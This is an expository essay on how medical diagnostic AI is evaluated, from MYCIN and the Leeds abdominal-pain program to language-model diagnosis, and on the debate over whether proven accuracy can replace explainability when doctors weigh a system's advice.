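MYCIN came first by only two ratings out of 80. On ten cases, that lead is no evidence that it prescribed better than the best of the faculty, but the result supports the claim that its advice was comparable to theirs. The judges could evidently tell weak prescribing from strong, since they approved so few of the student's choices.

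Experts from elsewhere approved, on average, only 55.5% of what the five Stanford faculty specialists prescribed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same ratings, in which pairs of judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. Judges who approved prescriptions at random, at the study's overall rate of 53.5%, would have agreed about half the time. The judges reached no two-thirds majority, for or against, on 53 of the 100 prescriptions.

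The same analysis scored each judge's own prescriptions using the ratings other judges had given to identical prescriptions. The judges averaged 69.9%, and four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN. The judges may have had an advantage, because they could read the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

MYCIN's drugs would have worked against the organism eventually found in all ten cases, so its 65% score does not mean that it was wrong about a third of the time. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, the judges who rejected its advice mostly wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, for example, four judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four added chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. The two groups disagreed about how far to guard against other organisms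 when doing so meant more side effects.

MYCIN's average score would not help a doctor decide whether to add the chloramphenicol. An explanation facility can help by showing which organisms MYCIN's recommendation was meant to cover and why the system ruled out the others. When experts disagree this much, a system can match them by giving advice that falls anywhere within a wide range of professional opinion, and the doctor may have good reasons to prefer different advice within that range.

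The last column of the table also shows how much the experts' ranking depends on the standard. Faculty specialist 1 won more approval than any other person but missed a treatable organism, while faculty specialist 5, whom the judges rated below the resident, missed none.

### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine care, but they did use a University of Leeds program for sudden abdominal pain. In its trials, researchers could compare the program's diagnoses with what surgeons later found.

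The program chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities using evidence. Of every 100 patients in the first trial, about 28 had appendicitis and 49 had non-specific pain. Suppose a certain tenderness occurs in 70% of people with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain (these two figures are invented). Then about 20 of the 28 patients with appendicitis have it, as do about 10 of the 49 with non-specific pain. A patient with the tenderness is therefore twice as likely to have appendicitis as non-specific pain, although appendicitis was less likely beforehand. The program combined many such findings, using records of earlier patients.

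Davis could hardly imagine anyone explaining this sort of program to an ordinary physician. The doctor filled in a form and read a printout in plain English. The program's builders thought the doctor needed to know only that the computer was fallible and that its "diagnosis" indicated probabilities based on the data fed into it. They compared the program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a clinician is free to disregard.

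In the first trial, published in 1972, the Leeds team studied 304 emergency patients at one surgical unit over 11 months. They gave the program the findings that the registrar, a surgeon in training, recorded on first seeing each patient, and they kept its answer from the clinicians. The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases (91.8%). The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%), even though some of them examined the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer.

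Most of the final diagnoses came from operations, so this standard was more reliable than the opinions used to judge MYCIN. But the trial covered only one unit, in the city where the team had developed the program, and the doctors were not yet using its advice.

### Forms, computers and feedback

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied doctors who used the system in eight British hospitals. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals installed it with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Operations that found nothing in need of emergency surgery fell from 313 a year to 174. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%,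 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The computer does not deserve all the credit, because the hospitals introduced it as part of a package. Doctors also received a structured form for recording symptoms and signs, and some received regular feedback on how accurate their own diagnoses had been. In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups with different parts of the package:

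| What the doctors had | Accuracy of the first diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 45.7% |
| Forms | 56.7% |
| Forms and computer | 64.8% |
| Forms, computer and feedback | 68% or higher in every hospital |

Accuracy rose 11 points after the paper form was introduced, and about eight more after the computer was. A statistical analysis that separated their contributions found them roughly equal. A form reminds an inexperienced doctor what to ask, and it probably pushes the doctor to commit to an answer. Before the trial, the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis in 14.0% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. That figure fell to 2.0%.

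The before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because it mixes the effect of the system with the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. For example, doctors may take more care when they know that researchers are watching them. Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients and the rate of arrivals had stayed the same, and they argue that staggering the start across the four hospitals corrected for the effect of being watched. They did not assign patients to the system at random because it was meant to teach doctors, who would have applied what they learned to the other patients. If the groups of doctors were similar, the gap between those with forms alone and those with forms and a computer is better evidence of the computer's effect than the overall rise.

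Doctors did not always consult the program. They completed forms for 77.3% of the patients who were supposed to have one. The researchers encouraged immediate use of the computer for 7,757 patients. Adams and colleagues report that someone obtained its answer for 75.1% of them, but their own counts, 3,451 patients for whom the doctor ran the program and 2,298 for whom a research assistant did, give 74.1%. The computer's answer was available for only about 45% of all patients in the test period. Of the 76 users who replied to a survey, 30.3% found the system time-consuming when they were busy, but nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

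The trial did not compare advice with and without explanations, so we cannot tell from it what explanations would have added. It does show that junior doctors can make considerably better decisions when they get a probability and a good form.

The program was right in only 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, compared with 91.8% in 1971. The hospitals and the past records used to calculate its probabilities had changed, among other things. Adams and colleagues point to the doctors who examined the patients, who were registrars in the original study and more junior in theirs. Because the program relies on the doctor's findings, errors in those findings can make its diagnosis wrong. The doctors' own accuracy differed even more between the studies, from 79.6% for senior clinicians in Leeds to 45.6% for the first doctor to see the patient. A program that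 is right 68% of the time is less accurate than those senior clinicians but much more accurate than the junior doctors, so saying that it matches doctors means little unless we know which doctors.

### Simulated patients

The largest recent claims of this kind concern language models. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that has a language model play a panel of doctors debating each case. The system asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of likely diseases until it settles on one.

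The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzling cases as challenges for its readers. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must ask for everything else. A language model holds the case file and answers each request. If someone orders a medical test that the published case doesn't mention, the model invents a result consistent with the rest of the file, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the final diagnosis against the published one. Physicians reviewed 508 of the replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Physicians also graded 112 of the final answers and disagreed with the grading model on five.

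MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These results are strong, and the method has advantages over older tests. Everyone gets the same patients, and answers are checked against a known diagnosis instead of a panel's opinion. A multiple-choice question includes the relevant findings, but here the system has to work out what to ask. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) quotes Dominic King, head of Microsoft AI's health unit: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

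But the size of the lead depends on what help the humans were allowed. Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, much as the paper form had helped the junior doctors in the British trial. The physicians also worked alone, and the study did not include specialist teams, although a generalist would normally call in a specialist for such a puzzling case.

The simulation also leaves out much of what made the Leeds program less accurate in ordinary use. The model that holds the file reports findings in clear clinical language, but a real patient may forget a symptom and a tired junior doctor may miss a sign. The invented test results fit the rest of the case, while a real laboratory sometimes returns a misleading one. Every journal case ends in a diagnosis worth publishing, whereas half of the Leeds patients had pain for which nobody found a cause. A hospital therefore cannot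 tell from a high score on the journal cases how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone who would have recovered without treatment. The emergency cases are a better guide to that, although they were also simulated.

The grading covers the final diagnosis and the estimated cost of the tests. It does not assess whether the panel's written debate would help a doctor spot a wrong answer, or what would happen to patients if doctors acted on the correct answers. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

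*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in which o1, an older OpenAI model, did better than physicians on a range of tasks, including giving second opinions on 76 real emergency-room cases. The summary recommends using such models only as an adjunct until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

### What an average hides

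Suppose ten of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example have a rare and dangerous illness. If the system misses all ten and makes 90 other errors, while the expert misses one and makes 99 others, both are still 90% accurate.

Trials seldom include enough rare cases to reveal such a difference. In the 1972 trial, the Leeds program correctly diagnosed all four patients with diverticular disease, an inflammation of the bowel wall. A program that was right only half the time would get all four right in one trial out of 16. Another eight patients had conditions not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a damaged spleen. The program could not have diagnosed any of them, because it divided its probabilities among the diseases on its list. The senior clinicians got only one of the eight right. As Swartout argued, an explanation could at least alert a surgeon to such a gap in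 the program's list.

An average also counts every error equally. Surgeons who mistake non-specific pain for appendicitis may operate needlessly, but if they make the opposite mistake, the appendix may burst. Suppose the second mistake is ten times as bad, and an expert and an AI system are both 90% accurate, each making 100 errors in 1,000 cases. If the expert's errors are 20 missed cases of appendicitis and 80 needless operations, they do 280 units of harm (20 × 10 + 80). If the system's errors are 80 missed cases and 20 needless operations, they do 820 (80 × 10 + 20).

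The Leeds team reported the two kinds of error separately, and the program did better than the senior clinicians on both. It missed one of the 85 cases of appendicitis and would have sent six patients with non-specific pain for surgery. The clinicians classified 27 such patients as having appendicitis, and six people who did have it waited more than eight hours for their operations. With MYCIN, the choice between the two kinds of error was harder. The doctors who had treated the meningitis patients never missed a treatable organism, partly because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Whether that was too cautious depends on how a doctor weighs the side effects against the chance of leaving a fatal infection untreated, and any single accuracy figure rests on an assumption about how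 to weigh them.

Finally, a test result applies only to the conditions of the test. One of MYCIN's ten cases called for a combination of two antifungal drugs then recommended only in recent issues of specialist journals. MYCIN did well partly because its builders kept adding such findings, and it would have fallen behind once they stopped.

Moving a program to another hospital can have a similar effect. At Whipps Cross Hospital in London, one of the eight in the British trial, 67% of the patients seen before the system arrived had non-specific pain, compared with 49% in the original Leeds trial. Suppose that 15% had appendicitis. Of every 100 patients, about 11 would then have appendicitis with the tenderness in the earlier example, and about 13 would have non-specific pain with the same tenderness. Non-specific pain would be the more probable diagnosis for a patient with this tenderness,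 but a program that kept the Leeds proportions would still choose appendicitis.

Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and the clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. That conclusion is too strong, because a less accurate program can still help a doctor who makes different mistakes and can tell when to trust it. But the figures are a serious warning against installing a program because of its record in Leeds. Before relying on it, a hospital would need to compare the program's answers with its own patients' final diagnoses, and repeat the check as its patients and staff change.

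## The argument that proven accuracy is enough

Suppose a hospital has checked a program's answers against its own patients' final diagnoses, found the program more accurate than its doctors, and arranged to repeat the check every year. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that this kind of evidence matters more than an explanation, and that a general preference for explainable systems, which he called a "lethal prejudice", would harm patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of the medical debate, names London as the figurehead of those who put accuracy first.

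### London's argument

London begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, because engineers know the relevant causes almost completely and can calculate their effects. Swartout wanted medical programs to meet a similar standard by showing that their advice followed from sound medical principles.

London first argues that medicine often cannot meet that standard because its knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, but its mechanism is still uncertain. London borrows an example from Aristotle, in which a person knows from experience that chicken is healthy but not that this is because it is lean. That person gives better advice than a theorist who knows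 that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

He then argues that tested results are often more reliable than the theories offered for them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They ended the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than those who were not.

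London's third premise is that doctors rely on judgement they may be unable to explain. Patients in the clinic are often older or sicker than those in clinical trials, so doctors adjust the treatment based on experience, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust it differently. London concludes that medical decisions are already opaque in much the same way as a neural network's.

The fourth premise is that inaccuracy harms people. If a black-box system reads 95% of 100,000 scans correctly and a more interpretable system reads 94% correctly, choosing the interpretable one means 1,000 more wrong readings. Some of those patients will go without treatment, and others will have tests they did not need.

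Finally, London doubts that a readable system offers much in return. People can see which associations it uses, but those associations may not be causes. One well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, but they died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care. London worries that people will mistake a readable model's associations for causes and use the model for decisions that nobody has tested it on.

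London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, validating a system for a stated task should come before explaining it. This claim is narrower than saying that only accuracy matters. He objects to a blanket preference for simpler models, but would accept a less accurate one given concrete assurance that its other benefits to patients outweighed the extra errors.

The validation he proposes is also demanding. Regulators would approve a system for named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions, and discourage other uses. Developers would test it on data from several settings and look for circumstances in which its accuracy breaks down. Next, a prospective trial, which enrols patients first and then follows what happens to them, would compare the system with standard care on results that matter to patients. Once the system was in use, the hospital would keep auditing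 it as patients and practices changed.

Few systems had passed such tests when the argument became popular. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) reports that most AI-based medical devices had reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. London's argument gives a hospital no reason to trust such a device, even if its maker believes it is accurate.

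### How far the comparison with drugs goes

An "explanation" here can be an understanding of how a model works or of how the world works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin separates the two in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) and uses the word for the first. Doctors who prescribe lithium lack an explanation of the world, because they don't know what the drug does in the brain. If they use a black box, what they lack is an explanation of the model. A hospital might have either kind of explanation without the other.

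Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic, Chan, who uses this difference against London. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even if she doesn't know how it works. If the trials had included few people of the patient's age, she could decide against it. A psychiatrist who follows a black box's recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient produced it, so she can't tell whether they should have counted. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can still compare the patient with the people whose data the developers used. That is a good answer if the developers recorded the relevant difference, such as age, and publish those details, but not if the recommendation depends on something that nobody thought to record.

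Another critic in the same review points out that drug trial results usually carry over to new hospitals better than AI trial results do. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen attribute such failures to the quality of the algorithm and its data, and add that an explainable system can also fail in a new setting. They are right about this case, because staff could see that the system was rejecting photographs even though they didn't know how it graded the rest, and a local trial would have exposed the problem. But the case shows that a hospital cannot rely on a single good trial of an AI system held elsewhere, as it might with a drug trial.

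### Reliability as a reason to believe

A doctor who acts on an AI system's unexplained answer seems to have no reason to believe it. In 2021, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma tried to answer this worry with a view they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, even if they know nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma apply the same idea to algorithms. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in trusting the dose it gives. They say their view "makes no attempts to solve" the opacity of such systems.

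They require more for reliability than a high test score. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people must also specify, program, use and maintain the algorithm in ways that indicate reliability. The indicators include formal methods of checking software, measures of performance, the competence of the experts involved and the standards of the research field. Buijsman gives the example of a system that assigns people a "criminality score" from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable because experts have good grounds for thinking that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

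This stricter standard makes the view more plausible, but it may also require some explanation. In Buijsman's example, everyone knows that the system uses faces because it receives nothing else. But a hospital system may receive thousands of items from a patient's record, and experts cannot judge whether it relies on sensible ones unless they can find out which ones it uses.

A system can also be accurate overall but unreliable for some patients. Suppose it is right about 950 of 1,000 patients, but only 20 of the 50 who have kidney failure. It is 95% accurate overall, 98% accurate for the other patients and 40% accurate for those with kidney failure. A doctor treating someone with kidney failure should use the 40% figure. A defender of accuracy can answer that developers should report results for each group of patients, which doesn't require explaining the system. But they can do so only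 for groups that somebody thought to check, and only if the test included enough people from each group. The patient Swartout worried about, for whom the usual rule fails, may not belong to any of these groups.

In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan replied to three common reasons for demanding explanations. The first is that decision-makers need justification. Like Durán and Jongsma, she answers that reliability can provide it.

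Another reason given for requiring explanations is that they are needed to detect discrimination. Krishnan answers that the pattern of a system's results is enough. If a system misses a disease in 20 of every 100 women who have it but only 10 of every 100 men, anyone with the results can see the disparity, and there are ways to reduce it without making the system readable. This is persuasive for groups that the records identify and that are large enough to compare. But the results don't show what causes a disparity, and the right way to correct it may depend on the cause.

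Krishnan's last reply is that people who disagree with a system need only know which features it used. Suppose a program estimates the risk of infection from age, temperature and a blood count, and the doctor has just noticed a rash. Even without knowing how the program weighs its inputs, the doctor can see from the list that it didn't consider the rash. But if the doctor and the program have the same information, the list gives the doctor no way to decide which judgement to trust. Buijsman is sceptical because, in experiments, seeing scores for each feature's importance has done little to help people use a system's advice better. Such scores contain more information than a list of features, so this evidence counts against Krishnan, except where the doctor has information that the system lacks.

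Even researchers who want AI to be interpretable accept that some systems need no explanation. In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim exempted two kinds. The first is systems whose mistakes have no serious consequences, such as a program that chooses which advertisement to show. The second is imperfect systems whose decisions people trust because they have studied the problem well and validated the system thoroughly in real use, such as machines that read postcodes on envelopes.

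London in effect asks for the second exemption to cover much of medicine. But a post office handles millions of letters, the postcodes rarely change, and a misdirected letter tends to come back. A hospital sees far fewer cases and may never learn whether a diagnosis was right. The Leeds program for abdominal pain might have seemed to qualify after its first trial, but it was much less accurate in wider use. So the exemption should lapse if nobody keeps checking the system's accuracy.

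### Experts who cannot explain themselves

People who argue that accuracy is enough often accuse their opponents of a double standard, because human experts are opaque too. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed. An experiment with artificial shapes measured how much of a skill people can put into words.

The researchers generated three-dimensional shapes called digital embryos and divided them into two categories that differed only subtly. On each trial, a volunteer saw an unlabelled shape between two labelled examples, one from each category, chose which category it belonged to, and then learned the right answer. Nobody told the volunteers what distinguished the categories. They began at chance level and needed an average of 760 trials, spread over about two weeks, to become reliable.

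The trained volunteers then classified more shapes and wrote an explanation for each decision. The researchers told them that a good explanation would enable a stranger to do the task. Four untrained people then tried to classify the same shapes with different kinds of help:

| Help from a trained volunteer | Performance of the untrained people |
|---|---|
| None | Chance |
| The explanation only | Above chance |
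| The decision only | Better than with the explanation |
| Both | About the same as with the decision only |

The explanations therefore conveyed part of the skill, but less of it than the answers alone did. Explanations that pointed to one spot on the shape helped more than those describing its overall form. Neither the trained volunteers nor the untrained people could predict which explanations would help. The untrained people's performance fell back to chance when the researchers told them that the same decisions and explanations came from novices.

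The experiment was small, and its volunteers had two weeks' practice with invented shapes rather than years of experience with patients. The researchers had also chosen categories that were hard to tell apart without training. Still, radiologists also learn partly from many labelled examples, so the experiment makes it more plausible that a good radiologist could give poor reasons for a correct reading. If a hospital relies on such a radiologist because of a strong record, London can ask why it would refuse a machine with a stronger one.

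One answer is that a patient or colleague can question a human decision-maker about the parts of the decision that matter to them. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, an article on the ethics of heart scans, makes this point while granting that the human brain is a black box and that people easily invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. This difference between people and AI has shrunk now that language models can answer follow-up questions at length. Neither a person's answers nor a model's necessarily describe how the decision was made.

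Buijsman has a better answer, which doesn't depend on people having accurate insight into themselves. When a doctor gives reasons for a decision, colleagues can judge whether those reasons support it. A radiologist who points to a shadow on the scan may be wrong about what first caught her eye, but another radiologist can look at the shadow and agree or disagree. People can judge a machine's reasons in the same way if those reasons refer to things they can check. This argument supports asking for justifications, but gives little support to demanding access to the machine's inner workings.

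People and machines also differ in how their errors spread. One radiologist's odd habit affects one hospital, but if 500 hospitals install the same system, they all get the same blind spot. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. A single human driver might make such a mistake, but thousands would not make it on the same night. Validation of a widely used system should therefore be stricter than the training and supervision that hospitals accept for one doctor.

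Blackman and Veerapen extend the comparison from doctors to medical practice in general. They cite estimates that as many as two in three patients have a symptom that remains unexplained, and that about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. In their view, this makes guidelines black boxes too. That stretches the term too far, because even if a guideline may not give good evidence for a recommendation, it states which patients the recommendation is for and what the doctor should do. A doctor who knows that a patient is different in a relevant way can see that the guideline doesn't fit, as with MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children.

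### Whether explainability costs accuracy

London's fourth premise matters only if explainable systems are less accurate. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency assumed that they often are when it announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016. Rudin calls it a myth that they must be. Hatherley and colleagues report her view that simple models can do as well as deep neural networks when the data consist of meaningful items such as age, blood pressure and past diagnoses, as is common in medicine. A readable model can even end up more accurate, because developers who understand its results can prepare the data better for the next version.

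Blackman and Veerapen think that mathematics settles the general question. Explainable systems are a subset of all possible systems, so the best explainable system cannot be better than the best system of any kind:

best accuracy among explainable systems ≤ best accuracy among all systems

This is true, but it does not contradict Rudin. The two sides of the formula may be equal, and the formula does not show how large the gap is when they are not. Developers also never search all possible systems. They have limited data and time, and restricting them to simple models can stop them from building one that has merely memorised quirks of the data. Blackman and Veerapen note that developers can guard against this in other ways, such as by testing the model on data they held back.

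The formula is more useful as an argument against rules that require explainability. It is still true with "benefit to patients" in place of "accuracy". A hospital that is free to choose any system can choose an explainable one if that would help patients most, so a rule cannot improve on the best choice. But this assumes that hospitals know which system is best for patients and choose it. A hospital that buys whichever system has the highest advertised accuracy might do better under such a rule.

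The size of the gap seems to depend on the task. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for explainable models to be less accurate. Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may have little advantage when predictions use a few items from a patient's record, but they expect explainable models to be meaningfully less accurate at tasks such as recognising images and analysing genetic sequences. Even for images, Rudin and a co-author noted in 2019 that researchers had made some networks more interpretable without losing much accuracy. The gap is probably widest for open-ended work. Nobody has written a points score that can choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, as MAI-DxO did when Microsoft tested it on difficult journal cases.

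Rudin would rule out black boxes for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. Nobody can strictly prove that an equally accurate interpretable model doesn't exist, but a regulator could ask a developer to make a serious attempt to build one. London should have no objection, because he wants developers to compare systems with the available alternatives, and his argument gives no reason to prefer a black box to an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

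### From accurate systems to accurate decisions

Hatherley and colleagues accept that London's comparison with aspirin and lithium is a powerful reply to anyone who would ban opaque systems altogether, but they think clinicians may reasonably prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. One reason is that accuracy isn't always what clinicians want most. In interviews they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI tool to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then examine themselves. Knowing why the tool picked an area may be more useful to the second group than a slight gain in accuracy.

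They add that designers should take the preference into account even if it is a prejudice, since a system that doctors refuse to use helps no patients. London could reply that if a prejudice leads to deaths, it is better to persuade the doctors to give it up than to change the system.

Their stronger objection is that a more accurate system need not lead to better results for patients, because doctors stand between the two. Buijsman develops the same point. As long as a person makes the final decision, the number of wrong decisions depends on how that person responds to the system:

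wrong decisions = system's errors − errors people catch + correct answers people overrule

The table applies this to the 100,000 scans in the earlier example, with invented figures for how the doctors respond.

| | Black box | Readable system |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Errors that doctors catch | 500 | 2,000 |
| Correct answers that doctors overrule | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions | 5,500 | 4,500 |

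Here the less accurate system leads to 1,000 fewer wrong decisions. The hospital would also do worse if it always followed the black box, with 5,000 wrong decisions. But the result depends on the invented figures. If the readable system's explanations made its mistakes more convincing, so that doctors caught only 200 of them, it would lead to 6,300 wrong decisions and the black box would be the better choice.

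Buijsman cites experiments in which people ignored accurate advice and others in which they followed bad advice, so he has good evidence that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the resulting decisions. His evidence that explanations reduce this difference is weaker. He acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation have done little to improve decisions, and suggests that they failed because they did not give people a real understanding of the system. That may be true, but if every explanation that fails to help is judged not to have been a real one, no experiment could count against his view. He puts more weight on a few studies in which researchers designed explanations to make the answers easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers.

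Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these difficulties, no one can object to it because of its results. He would prefer to use such systems for other tasks, such as suggesting which tests to order, so that doctors can explain the final diagnosis from the test results.

Buijsman is closer to London than he suggests. He says London considers only accuracy relevant, but the trials London asks for would compare what happens to patients with and without the system. The results would reflect both the errors that doctors catch and the correct answers that they overrule. His objection applies to a hospital that buys a system because of its score on stored test cases, but not to one that has followed London's whole procedure. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similarly practical view, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it may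 stop a system from working in new settings or stop clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

### Verification in place of explanation

Blackman and Veerapen analysed 34 publications from 25 journals over six years and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that make clinical decisions alone, mainly because patients have rights to a fair procedure, but not black boxes that advise a clinician. They criticise many supporters of explanation for treating the two as the same. A doctor who consults a black box can still weigh its answer against everything else known about the patient and give them reasons for the decision.

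That is a fair complaint, but their argument relies heavily on the distinction. They also cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones even with explanations. If so, it is hard to see why a clinician without an explanation would be a dependable safeguard. If a busy doctor accepts nearly everything a system recommends, the system is in effect making the decisions, even if its official role is to advise.

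*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI researchers stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations and have experts verify and certify systems instead. Panels of specialists would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify its performance under stated conditions, and keep records that others could audit. Users would rely on these experts, just as patients trust a pharmacist without understanding the pharmacology. The proposal does not reject models that people can understand directly, or research into how neural networks work internally.

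One of their arguments is that post hoc explanation, which uses a simpler second model to explain the first, defeats itself. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and would not need explaining. If the match is incomplete, a third model has to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. The second half of this argument fails because an incomplete explanation can still be useful. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people can use it without a second map to explain it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that approximate explanations can help users understand what a system does and make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Whether a particular explanation does so has to be tested, as does the accuracy of the system itself.

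Their positive proposal is stronger, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of verification. London asks for certification of a system's general performance, which leaves the doctor with the same problem when the doctor and the system disagree about one patient. Having an expert verify each answer would solve that problem if the expert could check the answer without knowing how the system reached it. A mathematician can check one of MACSYMA's integrals this way, but a physician with a puzzling diagnosis may have to order more tests or work through the case from the start. If the hospital has to do that for every patient, the system saves very little work.

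## Whether explanations help users catch the system's mistakes

An explanation might help a doctor check an AI system's diagnosis more quickly, for example by pointing to the shadow on a scan that supports it. Patients benefit only if the doctor then rejects more of the wrong diagnoses without rejecting too many of the right ones.

### What a person can add

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to operate, in which a person sees a system's advice and then decides. The system is right with probability a. The person follows right advice with probability f and overrides wrong advice with probability c. The final decision is right if the system is right and the person follows it, which happens in a share a·f of cases, or if the system is wrong and the person overrides it, which happens in a share (1 − a)·c. Adding the two gives:

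final accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·c

(With more than two possible answers, c should count only the overrides that end in the right answer.) The system alone would be right in a share a of cases, so the person improves on it only if

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − f)

The left side is the share of cases where the person corrects the system, and the right side is the share where the person overrules a correct answer.

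Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and two users each override 40% of its wrong answers, which corrects 40 of the 100 errors. The first user follows 97% of the right answers, so they overrule 27 of them and finish with 913 right decisions. The second follows only 90%, so they overrule 90 and finish with 850. The second user catches as many mistakes as the first but does worse than someone who accepts every answer and gets 900 right.

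The possible gain shrinks as the system improves, because users have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. The value of c stays at 40% throughout the table.

| System's accuracy | Gain if the user overrules no correct answers | Share of correct answers the user can overrule before the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 points | 17.1% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.4% |
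| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

Rearranging the inequality shows how well the user has to tell right advice from wrong:

c / (1 − f) > a / (1 − a)

To improve on the accuracy of a system that is right 90% of the time, a user must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, and more than 99 times as likely if the system is right 99% of the time. A user who overrides at random lowers the accuracy of any system that is right more than half the time.

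Appropriate reliance means that users accept most of the system's correct answers and catch most of its wrong ones. Over-reliance means that they catch few of the wrong ones. An explanation can raise one of these rates and lower the other. Suppose a system is 90% accurate, and an explanation raises the acceptance rate for correct answers by five percentage points but lowers the catch rate for wrong ones by ten. Final accuracy still improves by 3.5 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10), even though users catch fewer mistakes. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations help users catch errors.

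### When accurate advice is not enough

Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They earned extra pay for each right answer. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the advice and 53.9% with it. Buijsman attributes this to people keeping their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system.

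That cannot be the whole explanation. People who start at 55.5% accuracy and switch to the system's answer in 28% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, should close 28% of the gap between their accuracy and the system's and finish at about 64%. The participants finished lower than they started, so either they must have switched more readily when the system was wrong, or the system must have been less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw. The experiment is still a clear case of accurate advice that didn't help people.

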